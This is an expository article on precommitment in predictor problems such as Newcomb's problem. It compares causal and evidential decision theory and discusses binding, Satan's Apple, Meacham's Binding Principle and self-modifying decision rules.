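# Precommitment in decision problems with a predictor

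## Newcomb's problem and the gap between planning and choosing

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. In most of its standard problems, the outcome depends on the agent's act and on facts unconnected with the agent's reasoning, such as tomorrow's weather. A smaller family of problems adds a predictor, someone or something that forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs based on that forecast. In these problems, the plan that looks best beforehand can differ from the act that looks best when the time comes. The obvious remedy to try is precommitment, which means settling a later act in advance, whether by a contract with a penalty clause or just a firm resolve.

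The best-known problem of this kind is Newcomb's problem. William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised it, and it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the prediction.

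| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) spells out conditions that most tellings leave vague. The agent begins deliberating, with ample time, only after the predictor has examined it, made a forecast and filled the boxes. If the agent deliberated earlier, its thinking might influence the forecast. Neal also requires the predictor to be equally accurate about both kinds of agent, so a 99% predictor correctly forecasts 99% of the people who one-box and 99% of the people who two-box. A 99% success rate overall would not be enough, because if 99 people in 100 two-box, a predictor could reach that rate by forecasting two-boxing for everybody.

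### Two formulas

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent's choosing it. As a formula:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

The sum runs over the possible states S, P(S | A) is the probability of a state given act A, and U is the utility of the outcome, here simply the dollars. With a 99% accurate predictor the sums are:

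- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin, and it would still do so with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is R, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − R × $1,000,000, so one-boxing is better whenever R is above 0.5005. When the stakes are high enough, the predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance, which is why some people think the problem is less exotic than it looks. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) mentions employers judging whether an employee is trustworthy and spouses judging whether a partner will be faithful.

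Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. It has several near-equivalent formulations. The philosopher David Lewis's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives it, is:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts. Only two such hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem, that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. The important difference from EDT is that CDT does not condition the probability of K on the act A. The agent's act cannot change what is in the box, so CDT uses the same probability of a full box for both acts.

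Call that probability p. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 plus $1,000. Whatever p is, two-boxing wins by $1,000. This is the dominance argument: in either column of the table, the lower row pays more. (Not every two-boxer relies on it. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject the causal version of the dominance principle and defend two-boxing on other grounds.)

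*Can you control the past?* calculates CDT's expected payoffs for p = 1%, which are $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The $11,000 matches EDT's figure because an agent certain to two-box should put the chance of a full box at about 1%. The two theories can therefore agree about what two-boxers can expect to earn. They disagree about the expected value of one-boxing for such an agent, which is $990,000 under EDT and $10,000 under CDT.

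### Three things called an inconsistency

Nozick presented the problem as a clash between two principles of choice. Dominance favours taking two boxes, while maximising expected utility with conditional probabilities favours taking one. CDT ends that clash by changing the probabilities, so that both principles favour two boxes. Rival theories still disagree about what to choose at that single moment. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. Neal, writing fifty-seven years after Nozick, still finds no consensus.

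One-boxers often ask why, if two-boxers are so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because when they chose, "there were no millions to be had". In his view, the predictor had reserved the riches for people who choose irrationally. This is a consistent defence of the act of two-boxing, but an agent who hears about the problem before the predictor makes its prediction is in a different position, because that agent can still get the million.

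That agent's problem is dynamic inconsistency, a foreseeable mismatch between the plan a theory ranks best beforehand and the acts the same theory recommends later, even though the agent's goals haven't changed. Someone who swears off drink in the morning and wants whisky by evening is not an example if their desires changed.

The third kind of "inconsistency" is a fault in the problem rather than in any theory. Some problems describe the predictor in a way that means no forecast could come true for certain agents. This doesn't happen in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, because the agent never sees what the predictor did, but it can happen when the boxes are transparent.

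### Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday

Suppose the agent hears about the problem on Monday. On Tuesday the predictor examines the agent, makes its forecast and fills the boxes. On Wednesday the agent chooses. A plan is a list of acts, one for each choice point in a sequence. This sequence has one choice point, so the agent has two possible plans, to one-box or to two-box on Wednesday.

On Monday CDT ranks the one-boxing plan first. The predictor has not yet made its forecast, and if it works from the agent's state of mind on Tuesday, the plan the agent forms on Monday helps cause that forecast. Assuming the agent will carry out whichever plan it adopts, the causal value of the one-boxing plan is $990,000 and that of the two-boxing plan is $11,000. These figures match EDT's, but here they measure the effects of adopting each plan.

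On Wednesday, CDT recommends taking both boxes, for a gain of $1,000. The agent wants money exactly as much as it did on Monday and has learned nothing about the contents of the box. The only change is that the forecast was made on Tuesday, so the agent can no longer affect it. On Monday, anyone, including the agent, can already foresee this mismatch between plan and choice.

Under EDT, one-boxing is the better choice on both Monday and Wednesday, because the probability of a full box given one-boxing is 99% on both days.

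The Monday ranking depends on what the predictor examined. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a forecast made from the agent's DNA at birth. No plan the agent later forms can influence that forecast, so CDT favours two-boxing at every date from birth onwards. The agent will probably leave with $1,000, even though there is no dynamic inconsistency. Ending up poor and departing from an earlier plan are therefore separate objections to a theory, and a remedy for one may not fix the other.

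Schwarz observes in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that the agent in the standard version learns of the prediction only after the predictor has made it. "Best beforehand" then has to mean what the agent would have wanted from an earlier standpoint it never occupied. Cooper and colleagues call this standpoint, real or hypothetical, *ex ante*. They judge policies from it as EDT does, which makes one-boxing the best policy even in the DNA case.

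A CDT agent cannot avoid the inconsistency by planning better. Everitt and colleagues describe a closely related fault, time inconsistency, in which an agent plans its next act, everything turns out as it foresaw, and it then does something else. They attribute this to bad planning, because the agent mispredicted what it would do. They propose calculating backwards, so that each act is the best one given how the agent will really behave at later steps. A CDT agent that plans this way knows on Monday that it will two-box on Wednesday, but it still ranks a plan it will not follow $979,000 above the one it will follow.

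Defenders of CDT reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a rational person should prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, but that the act of one-boxing on Wednesday is still irrational. Someone who two-boxes may have failed to prepare properly but has still chosen correctly in the resulting situation. On this view, how to plan and how to choose are different questions and may have different answers. The view is coherent, but it means that a CDT agent on Monday has reason to want to one-box on Wednesday, even though its reasoning on Wednesday will lead it to two-box. The agent can avoid this by binding itself, which means acting earlier in a way that leaves its later self no choice.

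### Both boxes transparent

The gap between planning and choosing may be a problem for EDT as well as CDT. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* reports a widespread view that EDT is the theory for people moved by the "why aren't you rich" argument, and offers a variant of Newcomb's problem as a counterexample. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two of the founders of CDT, devised the original form of that variant.

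In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a version in which the predictor fills the large box if and only if it forecasts that the agent will one-box on seeing it full.

Now the agent's act can depend on what it sees, and a plan in the simple sense no longer captures everything. The right object is a policy: a function that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. With two possible observations and two acts there are four policies. A 99% accurate predictor gives them these average winnings:

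| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| one-box | two-box | $990,010 |
| one-box | one-box | $990,000 |
| two-box | two-box | $11,000 |
| two-box | one-box | $10,010 |

The top row comes from 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000. An agent with this policy usually finds the million and takes it, leaving the $1,000. When the predictor errs, the agent finds the other box empty and takes the $1,000. The third row is for an agent that always takes both boxes, which gets $1,000 99% of the time and $1,001,000 the other 1%.

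These averages use the agent's prior, meaning its probabilities before the observation in question. Judged by the prior, EDT ranks the top policy first, because following that policy is excellent evidence of a full box. Then the agent looks, and updates: it replaces the prior with probabilities conditional on what it has observed. Suppose it sees the million. The probability of a full box is now 1 whichever act it considers, so EDT compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and recommends taking both. Suppose instead that it sees an empty box. The comparison is $0 with $1,000, and the recommendation is the same. An EDT agent therefore two-boxes whatever it sees, the predictor foresees this, and the agent averages $11,000 under a theory that had ranked a $990,010 policy first. That is dynamic inconsistency again. (There is a dissent: *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023)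 models the transparent problem in a way that has EDT one-box. Meacham, Schwarz, Arbital and MacDermott and colleagues all have it two-box.)

In the transparent problem, CDT goes wrong on Tuesday, when the predictor finishes its work and CDT switches to taking both boxes. EDT makes the same switch on Wednesday, when the agent looks. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) explains why looking affects only EDT. In its small-stakes Newcomb problem, Mary can take box A, which holds $10 or nothing, or take A together with a box holding $1. The predictor is 90% reliable, so EDT values taking A alone at $9 and taking both at $2. Mary types her choice into a computer, then sees the contents before anyone reads her instruction. Taking both is now worth $1 rather than nothing if A is empty, and $11 rather than $10 if A is full. Mary could tell in advance that she would prefer both boxes after looking, whatever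 she saw.

Learning alone can lead an EDT agent to a reversal it could foresee, because EDT weights outcomes by probabilities conditional on the act, and the conditional probabilities an agent expects to have after learning something need not average out to its current ones. CDT weights outcomes by the unconditional probabilities P(K), which do average out for an agent that updates properly, so learning alone never leads a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem to a reversal it could foresee. The CDT agent reverses between Monday and Wednesday because what its acts can influence changes.

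Arntzenius counts this against EDT. If a friend shared your goals and initial beliefs but had more information, and could only advise you how to act, surely you should take the advice. A better-informed future self is such a friend. The blog post *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* shows that this argument favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because a friend who had looked inside the opaque box would tell you to take both whatever was in it. Another post on the same blog, *Desire Reflection*, doubts that EDT really breaks the principle behind this argument, since one would then expect it to break the parallel principle for beliefs. A more practical worry is that, although the friend's advice is worth $1,000 once the opaque box has been filled or left empty, an agent known to follow such advice will seldom find it full.

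EDT agents that foresee a mismatch between their policy and their later act will try to stay ignorant. Everitt and colleagues consider a Newcomb problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Their CDT agent is indifferent to looking, since it will take both boxes anyway. Their EDT agents refuse to look, because they know they would two-box if they did. The mismatch leads directly to this odd behaviour of turning down free information about the very thing they are deciding on.

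Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) describes the general fault as a failure of self-recommendation. A decision rule is self-recommending if the policy an agent carries out by following it is among the policies the rule ranks best. Some failures are harmless, such as those of an agent who expects to forget things or whose goals will change, so Meacham considers only agents who update correctly, keep their goals and expect to stick to the rule. EDT fails even for these agents. In the transparent problem, it assigns a higher value to following the rule "take only the large box, whatever you see" than to following EDT. Updateless decision theory, which applies the best policy as judged by the prior, is one attempt to avoid this defect.

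### Agents who would falsify every forecast

In the transparent problem above, the predictor forecasts what the agent will do *on seeing the large box full*. A simpler wording, in which the predictor fills the box if it forecasts one-boxing, fails for an agent with the policy in the bottom row of the table, which is to two-box if the million is there and one-box if it is not. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it fills the box, and the agent takes both. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and the agent takes only the large box. Both forecasts turn out wrong, so the predictor cannot be 99% accurate about this agent. This contradiction comes from the wording of the problem, not from any theory of choice.

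Meacham handles this by excluding agents whose dispositions would make a correct prediction impossible. That still leaves the agent who one-boxes on seeing the million and two-boxes on seeing an empty box. Either prediction about this agent would be correct, so the predictor in effect picks the agent's choice. Meacham suggests assuming that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty. That policy, which averaged $990,010 before, then earns $1,000, and the best remaining policy is to one-box no matter what.

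MacDermott and colleagues prefer to specify which observation the forecast is about, so that no agent has to be excluded. The contrarian would two-box on seeing a full box, so the predictor forecasts that and leaves the box empty. The agent sees the empty box, takes only that box, and gets nothing. The forecast was still correct, because it was only about what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

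A forecast should depend on the agent's policy and never directly on its act. If the act depends on what the agent sees, and what the agent sees depends on a forecast of the act, the dependence is circular, and for some agents no forecast can be correct. Forecasting how the policy responds to one specified observation avoids this circularity, because the policy is in place before the agent sees anything. But when the large box is empty, nobody can check the forecast against what the agent did, because the forecast was about what the agent would do on seeing a million dollars. A record of what agents did after finding the box empty is therefore no evidence that the predictor is 99% accurate about what they would have done with the money in view.

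## Binding oneself before the prediction

Binding is the most direct remedy for the CDT agent's mismatch between Monday and Wednesday. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes it as an irrevocable commitment to a plan. Once bound, the agent has no decisions left to make. Schwarz compares the later self to an automaton that carries out the plan without weighing its own information or goals.

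By this standard, even a sincere promise is not binding if the agent could break it, and neither is a fine. Suppose that on Monday the agent signs a contract to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. On Wednesday, two-boxing then pays $1,000 less than one-boxing, whatever the opaque box holds, so CDT recommends one-boxing. The agent one-boxes because the contract has changed the payoffs, but it still has a choice, which binding would have removed without changing the payoffs.

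### Extra options or extra willpower

Meacham distinguishes two ways to picture an agent that can bind itself. The agent might have extra options, which are acts available now that each lead directly to the result of a whole course of action. Or it might have extra willpower, so that it carries out whatever it plans.

Meacham argues that Arntzenius and colleagues must mean extra options, because they hold that agents who follow standard decision theory (CDT or EDT) do better when they can bind themselves. Willpower wouldn't have that effect. A strong-willed CDT agent that plans to two-box will two-box, like every other CDT agent. If it planned to one-box and then chose to do so on Wednesday, it would be making a choice that CDT forbids, so it would no longer be a CDT agent.

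To make the idea exact, Meacham uses a decision tree, a branching diagram in which each node is a decision problem and each branch is an act available there. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. It resembles a policy, but it takes into account the agent's current probabilities, goals and options, not just its observations. The *binding closure* of a tree is the same tree with one "binding act" added to every node for each comprehensive strategy. A binding act has the outcome that following its strategy from that node onwards would have had, so it lets the agent skip to the end of the tree. An agent can bind itself, in the sense of having extra options, if its actual tree already contains these acts.

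In Newcomb's problem, the original tree has a single choice, on Wednesday. The binding closure adds a choice on Monday between binding oneself to one-box, binding oneself to two-box, and leaving the matter open. CDT can evaluate the Monday choice without amendment because binding oneself is an ordinary act with causal effects. One effect of binding oneself to one-box is a favourable forecast.

Meacham also allows partial binding acts, which fix what the agent will do in a certain situation and leave its other choices open. For instance, when both boxes are transparent, an agent could bind itself to one-box if it sees the million but remain free to choose if the large box is empty.

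### The price and the deadline

How much should a CDT agent pay for this on Monday? Let R be the predictor's accuracy, and assume that the predictor is as accurate about bound agents as about free ones. The agent compares two prospects:

- Bound to one-box: R × $1,000,000
- Unbound, and so two-boxing on Wednesday: (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Subtracting gives the value of binding:

(2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

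With a 99% accurate predictor, the agent would pay up to $979,000 to bind itself, which is how much more it valued the one-boxing plan than the plan it was going to follow. This maximum price falls to $199,000 at 60% accuracy and to zero at 50.05%. If the predictor can read the binding directly, it may predict bound agents' choices almost perfectly, and the price rises from $979,000 towards $989,000.

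By Tuesday night the predictor has made its prediction, and the same binding is no longer worth making. By the dominance argument, a CDT agent now expects $1,000 more if it stays free than if it is bound to one-boxing, so it would pay nothing to bind itself and up to $1,000 to avoid being bound.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the same deadline in a case with a copy instead of a predictor. A CDT agent will face an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each and mutual defection only 1. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent alter itself to cooperate, since the copy will inherit the alteration and both will get 2. If the agent misses that chance and gets another after the copying, CDT recommends against the alteration, because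 the two are now causally separate and each treats the other's behaviour as fixed, even though both will follow the same reasoning.

Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher Simon Burgess with explaining why CDT recommends paying for the chance to precommit. Burgess's 2004 solution divides Newcomb's problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has gained the information for its forecast. In the first stage the agent can influence whether the million goes into the box, and it should commit itself to one-boxing. In the second stage it no longer has that influence, and its evidence favours two-boxing. Burgess treats the forecast and the choice as effects of a common cause, possibly the state of the agent's brain when the predictor examined it. The agent cannot expect to trick the predictor. If it reaches the second stage without having committed itself, it should take both boxes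 and accept that it will probably get only $1,000.

This seems right as an account of what CDT recommends at each date, but the early advice only works if the commitment lasts until the late stage. An agent that "commits" on Monday and then reconsiders on Wednesday will find that its reasons favour two boxes, and a good predictor will have foreseen that. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, uses the toxin puzzle to make the underlying point that one can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform it. In that puzzle, a person can win a prize for intending to drink a mild poison, whether or not they then drink it. Binding avoids the difficulty because a bound agent doesn't need a reason to take one box on Wednesday.

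Burgess's advice also doesn't help an agent whose early stage ended before it could act. In the DNA case, a CDT agent would never have paid to bind itself.

### A contract to give up smoking

Problems that look alike can differ in how much an agent would pay to bind itself. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion problem, which they take from Brian Skyrms. In the imaginary world of the second problem, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Smoking does not cause the cancer, and only 1% of people without the lesion get it. The agent can't tell whether it has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000.

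The payoffs have the same pattern as in Newcomb's problem. Something beyond the agent's control determines whether it gets the million, and the agent then decides whether to accept a sure $1,000. CDT recommends accepting the $1,000 in both problems, by two-boxing and by smoking. EDT in its standard form recommends declining it in both, because one-boxing is good evidence of a full box and not smoking is good evidence of a healthy artery. Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent must treat the two problems alike.

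Suppose someone offers a CDT agent two binding contracts. One commits it to one-boxing and takes effect before the forecast. The other commits it to not smoking and takes effect before the cancer spreads. The agent would pay up to $979,000 for the Newcomb contract. It wouldn't take the smoking contract even for free, because it would give up the $1,000 pleasure of smoking without changing its chance of cancer. It would still refuse if the smoking contract took effect before the lesion formed, because in this problem the lesion doesn't depend on what the agent is going to do.

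Yudkowsky and Soares infer that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differ in a way that matters for choice, because a predictor bases its forecast on an accurate model of the agent, while a lesion does not model the agent. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it fixed the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or accurately modelled. Such an agent one-boxes and smokes, and they say it does not need binding contracts because it can adopt the best disposition on the spot.

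The contrast shows that the two problems are different. It doesn't show that one-boxing is the right choice on Wednesday, because CDT explains both prices without FDT. The Newcomb contract causes a favourable forecast, which is valuable, while the smoking contract causes nothing valuable. If the two contracts were offered on Tuesday night, the CDT agent would turn both down for the same reason. CDT and FDT differ on whether the predictor's model of the agent should still count after the predictor has finished with it, and the agent's behaviour on Monday can't settle that.

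### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius and colleagues think that the usefulness of binding also bears on how to judge theories of choice. Meacham states their view as the *Binding Principle*, according to which a counterintuitive result is not a mark against a theory of decision making if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Their paper suggests the principle without stating it, but they confirmed to Meacham that it is what they mean. Without some restriction, the principle would wrongly excuse a rule that agents should maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they can't, because the rule's terrible advice would affect only agents who can't. Meacham therefore suggests limiting the principle to rules whose advice depends only on the agent's current probabilities, utilities and options.

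A case without a predictor motivates the principle. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2 to Eve, the next is worth 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on, so the whole apple is worth 1. Eve suffers no penalty if she takes finitely many pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, a penalty of 10.

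Eve is sure that her answer to one offer has no bearing on her answers to the others. At the first piece, she reasons that she will accept either infinitely many of the remaining pieces or finitely many. If infinitely many, refusing this piece won't keep her in Eden. If finitely many, taking it won't get her expelled. Either way, she is better off by 1/2 if she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing everything would have left her with 0, and she can foresee all of this before the first offer.

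A resolution doesn't help her. She might declare at the outset that she will take a million pieces and then stop, but after the millionth piece she will compare taking one more with refusing it, and taking it will be better. If she can bind herself to stop after a million, she keeps nearly all of the apple and stays in Eden. (There is no best number to choose, since a million and one would have been slightly better, but any large number is good enough.)

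Eve's binding has to be perfect. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with noticing that if she has an independent chance of even one in ten million of slipping at each later offer, then with probability 1 she will take infinitely many pieces. Imperfect binding matters less in Newcomb's problem, because there is only one later act to secure.

Arntzenius and colleagues say Eve is not irrational. They imagine replacing her with an infinite series of advisors in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece and each caring only about Eve's interests. Advisor 37 knows that their advice won't change what the others recommend, and so should recommend taking piece 37. The advisors have no rational way to coordinate, and Eve at different moments is in the same position as the different advisors. An evidential decision theorist would object that an advisor who advises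 against taking a piece gets evidence that the others, being similar, will do the same. Arntzenius and colleagues, who describe themselves as causal decision theorists, don't accept this reasoning.

They also reject the suggestion that each of Eve's choices is rational while the sequence as a whole is not. People face particular decisions at particular times, so a standard that applied only to whole sequences would never give anyone a reason to do anything. In their view, rational agents in Eve's position are "punished, not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind."

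In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, each of Eve's choices improves on the one before, but the limit of the sequence is far worse than the values leading up to it. That brings her close to having intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which most theorists consider plainly irrational. An agent like this is open to a money pump, a series of deals that each look worth taking but together guarantee a loss, even though no single preference looks defective.

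### Who ends up rich

Meacham shows that the Binding Principle not only excuses Eve but also changes the outcome of the "why ain'cha rich?" argument in a direction a causal decision theorist would not want.

According to the argument, the foreseeable wealth of one-boxers is a reason to prefer EDT to CDT. Gibbard and Harper replied that the predictor is simply rewarding irrationality. Lewis adopted this reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* but acknowledged that it achieves little, because he concluded that one-boxers, unlike two-boxers, need not accept that a predictor could reward irrationality.

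He imagines the predictor announcing that from now on it will leave a million whenever it forecasts the choice that EDT counts as irrational, whichever that is. If one-boxing is the irrational choice, then one-boxing is strong evidence of a million, which makes it rational under EDT. The same goes for two-boxing. If the two choices rank equally under EDT, neither is irrational, so the predictor leaves no million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, which contradicts the equal ranking. The announcement is therefore inconsistent, because openly rewarding a choice for being irrational under EDT makes it rational under EDT. The announcement doesn't change which choice is rational under CDT, which ignores what the choice is evidence of. Lewis called the result a standoff.

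Meacham finds Gibbard and Harper's reply unsatisfying for a similar reason. It shows only that two-boxers can consistently explain why they are poor, which is a weak defence. A better reply would give cases in which EDT agents also foreseeably end up poor, such as the transparent-box version, where CDT and EDT agents both take two boxes and usually get $1,000. The argument would then count against both theories and give no reason to prefer EDT.

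Arntzenius goes further, with a case in which EDT agents do worse than CDT agents. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. Before each game the agent bets on one of the teams:

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

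Without a predictor, both theories recommend the Yankees. But before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose. If the EDT agent hears that it will win, it compares winning $1 on the Yankees with winning $2 on the Red Sox and chooses the Red Sox. If it hears that it will lose, it compares losing $2 on the Yankees with losing $1 on the Red Sox and again chooses the Red Sox. So it backs the Red Sox in all ten games, and on average it wins one bet and loses nine, losing $7 overall. The CDT agent treats the announcement as irrelevant, because neither the announcement nor the bet affects who wins the game. It backs the Yankees every time and finishes $7 ahead on average.

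*Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012) argues that the example is subtly incoherent, in a way that undermines its force against EDT. There is also a difficulty on the causal side. A CDT agent that is sure it will back the Yankees, and then hears that it will lose, can infer that the Red Sox will win. It earns its $7 only if it backs the Yankees anyway, as if it had learned nothing about the game.

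According to Meacham, even if the example works, the Binding Principle takes away its force, because an EDT agent that can bind itself will commit to betting on the Yankees before the predictor says anything. At that point EDT values each Yankees bet at $0.70 and each Red Sox bet at −$0.70, so binding is worth $14 over the ten games. Binding also helps an EDT agent when the boxes are transparent. With a 99% accurate predictor, binding itself to one-box whatever it sees raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. A CDT agent gains the same $979,000 by binding itself when the large box is opaque, but the deadline is different. The EDT agent can wait until just before it looks, because until then binding itself is still good evidence of a full box.

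So EDT agents end up poor in these cases only if they can't bind themselves, and under the principle that doesn't count against EDT. The same defense isn't available to CDT. If the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born, a CDT agent won't bind itself to one-box even when it can, since nothing it does can affect the forecast. It takes both boxes and gets $1,000. This result can't be blamed on an inability to bind itself, because the agent had that ability and saw no reason to use it. Arntzenius and colleagues wanted to protect CDT from Eve's misfortune, but the principle they used doesn't defeat the "why ain'cha rich?" argument for EDT.

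An EDT agent whose initial probabilities already encode what the boxes contain never sees any reason to bind itself and ends up as poor as a CDT agent. One might think this exposes EDT in the same way, but Meacham replies that the complaint is different. The "why ain'cha rich?" argument is embarrassing because agents can expect in advance that one act goes with greater wealth and will nonetheless choose the other. An EDT agent that has always known the opaque box to be empty correctly expects one-boxers in its position to get nothing.

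The principle also fixes what Meacham calls a failure of self-recommendation, in which a theory ranks following some other rule above following itself. By EDT's standards, an EDT agent with binding acts does as well in the transparent problem as an agent following any other rule. The same is true, by CDT's standards, of a CDT agent with binding acts in Satan's Apple. CDT can recommend itself even when the prediction was made before the agent's birth, because two-boxing was always the better policy by CDT's causal standard, though the agent still ends up poor.

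### Changing the problem

Meacham shows how much the Binding Principle would accomplish, but then rejects it. An agent with binding acts has more options than an agent without them, so the two face different decision problems. A theory's good advice in one problem does not excuse its bad advice in another. Eve would have been all right if she could have bound herself, but that is a different situation, and her theory still led her to −9 in this one.

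Meacham supports this with an analogy to randomised choice. Critics of CDT point to problems such as Death in Damascus, where a man is trying to avoid Death, who has predicted which city he will be in. Whichever city the man settles on, the other looks safer. Some defenders answer that the problem disappears if he can let a coin decide. But most people have no coin whose outcome an expert predictor can't foresee, and giving the man one raises his chance of survival from almost zero to one half. Meacham argues that it would be implausible to excuse every bad result that arises only for agents without such a coin, and that the Binding Principle does the same for agents who can't bind themselves. Omniscience would also be useful, but nobody thinks that a theory may therefore give bad advice to everyone who lacks it.

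Part of the Binding Principle's appeal comes from a weaker claim that Meacham accepts. If no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, it would be unfair to blame one rule for failing to avoid it. This doesn't help CDT or EDT, because some rules do avoid such results without binding. Meacham constructs one, cohesive decision theory, which prescribes whatever the agent would initially have wanted to bind itself to. It allows Eve to stop after finitely many pieces even though nothing forces her to. The bad results therefore count against CDT and EDT, though Meacham allows that one of them might still be the best theory overall.

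This objection succeeds against the principle as stated. If a theory is meant to guide agents in the situation they are in, we should judge it partly by its advice to agents who can't bind themselves.

Schwarz is more sympathetic to the other side and suggests that an ideally rational agent may need the ability to bind itself as well as the ability to randomise, which Schwarz had already defended as a requirement. On this view, an agent in Eve's position who cannot bind herself falls short of ideal rationality. Schwarz attributes this view to Arntzenius and colleagues, but their claim is weaker. They deny that being unable to bind oneself is a deficiency in rationality and say only that rational agents should welcome the ability.

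If Schwarz is right, Meacham's analogy is less damaging, since the comparison with randomising no longer counts as a reduction to absurdity. But a theory of ideal agents who can always bind themselves gives no guidance to agents who can't, and that includes most people. The ability to bind themselves also wouldn't make CDT agents rich if the prediction was made before they were born, because they wouldn't use it.

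### What a bound agent does on Wednesday

Schwarz accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that ideal agents who know about Newcomb's problem in advance would bind themselves on Monday to one-box on Wednesday. Schwarz concludes that these agents would one-box on Wednesday without deciding to, so a rational agent can end up one-boxing even if, as Schwarz believes, no agent can rationally decide to one-box. Both sides can use this conclusion. CDT endorses binding on Monday and has nothing to evaluate on Wednesday, because the agent no longer has any options to compare.

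An agent that has only cultivated a disposition to one-box, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's defence of CDT, still chooses freely on Wednesday, so CDT applies to that choice. The entry explains CDT's verdict by distinguishing conditional from nonconditional rationality. An act is conditionally rational if it is rational given the agent's present circumstances, regardless of any mistakes that led to them. Nonconditional rationality takes those mistakes into account. CDT's claim is that two-boxing is conditionally rational.

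Under either account, the agent has the same reasons on Wednesday as it had before it prepared. Suppose the binding is a contract, and on Wednesday a lawyer offers to have it annulled for $500. If the contract allows the agent to accept, CDT recommends paying, since the agent will then take both boxes and end up $500 better off whatever the opaque box contains. A predictor that foresaw the offer would have left the box empty on Tuesday. The binding was therefore worth $979,000 on Monday only if nobody would later be able to sell the agent a release from it.

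## Committing to a rule for problems not yet met

In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent learns about the boxes only after the prediction has been made, so it doesn't want to bind itself to one-boxing. But it could decide earlier, before hearing of any particular problem, to one-box in every problem of this kind it may meet. Schwarz calls this pre-emptive binding, and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn recommends it. The most thorough way to do it is self-modification, in which an agent replaces its decision rule with another.

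### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite its decision rule once, on 1 June, and thinks it may someday face Newcomb's problem. CDT evaluates the rewrite by its effects, as it does any other act. If a predictor examines the agent after 1 June, the new rule will help cause the prediction, so the agent adopts a rule that tells it to one-box when the predictor examined it after that date.

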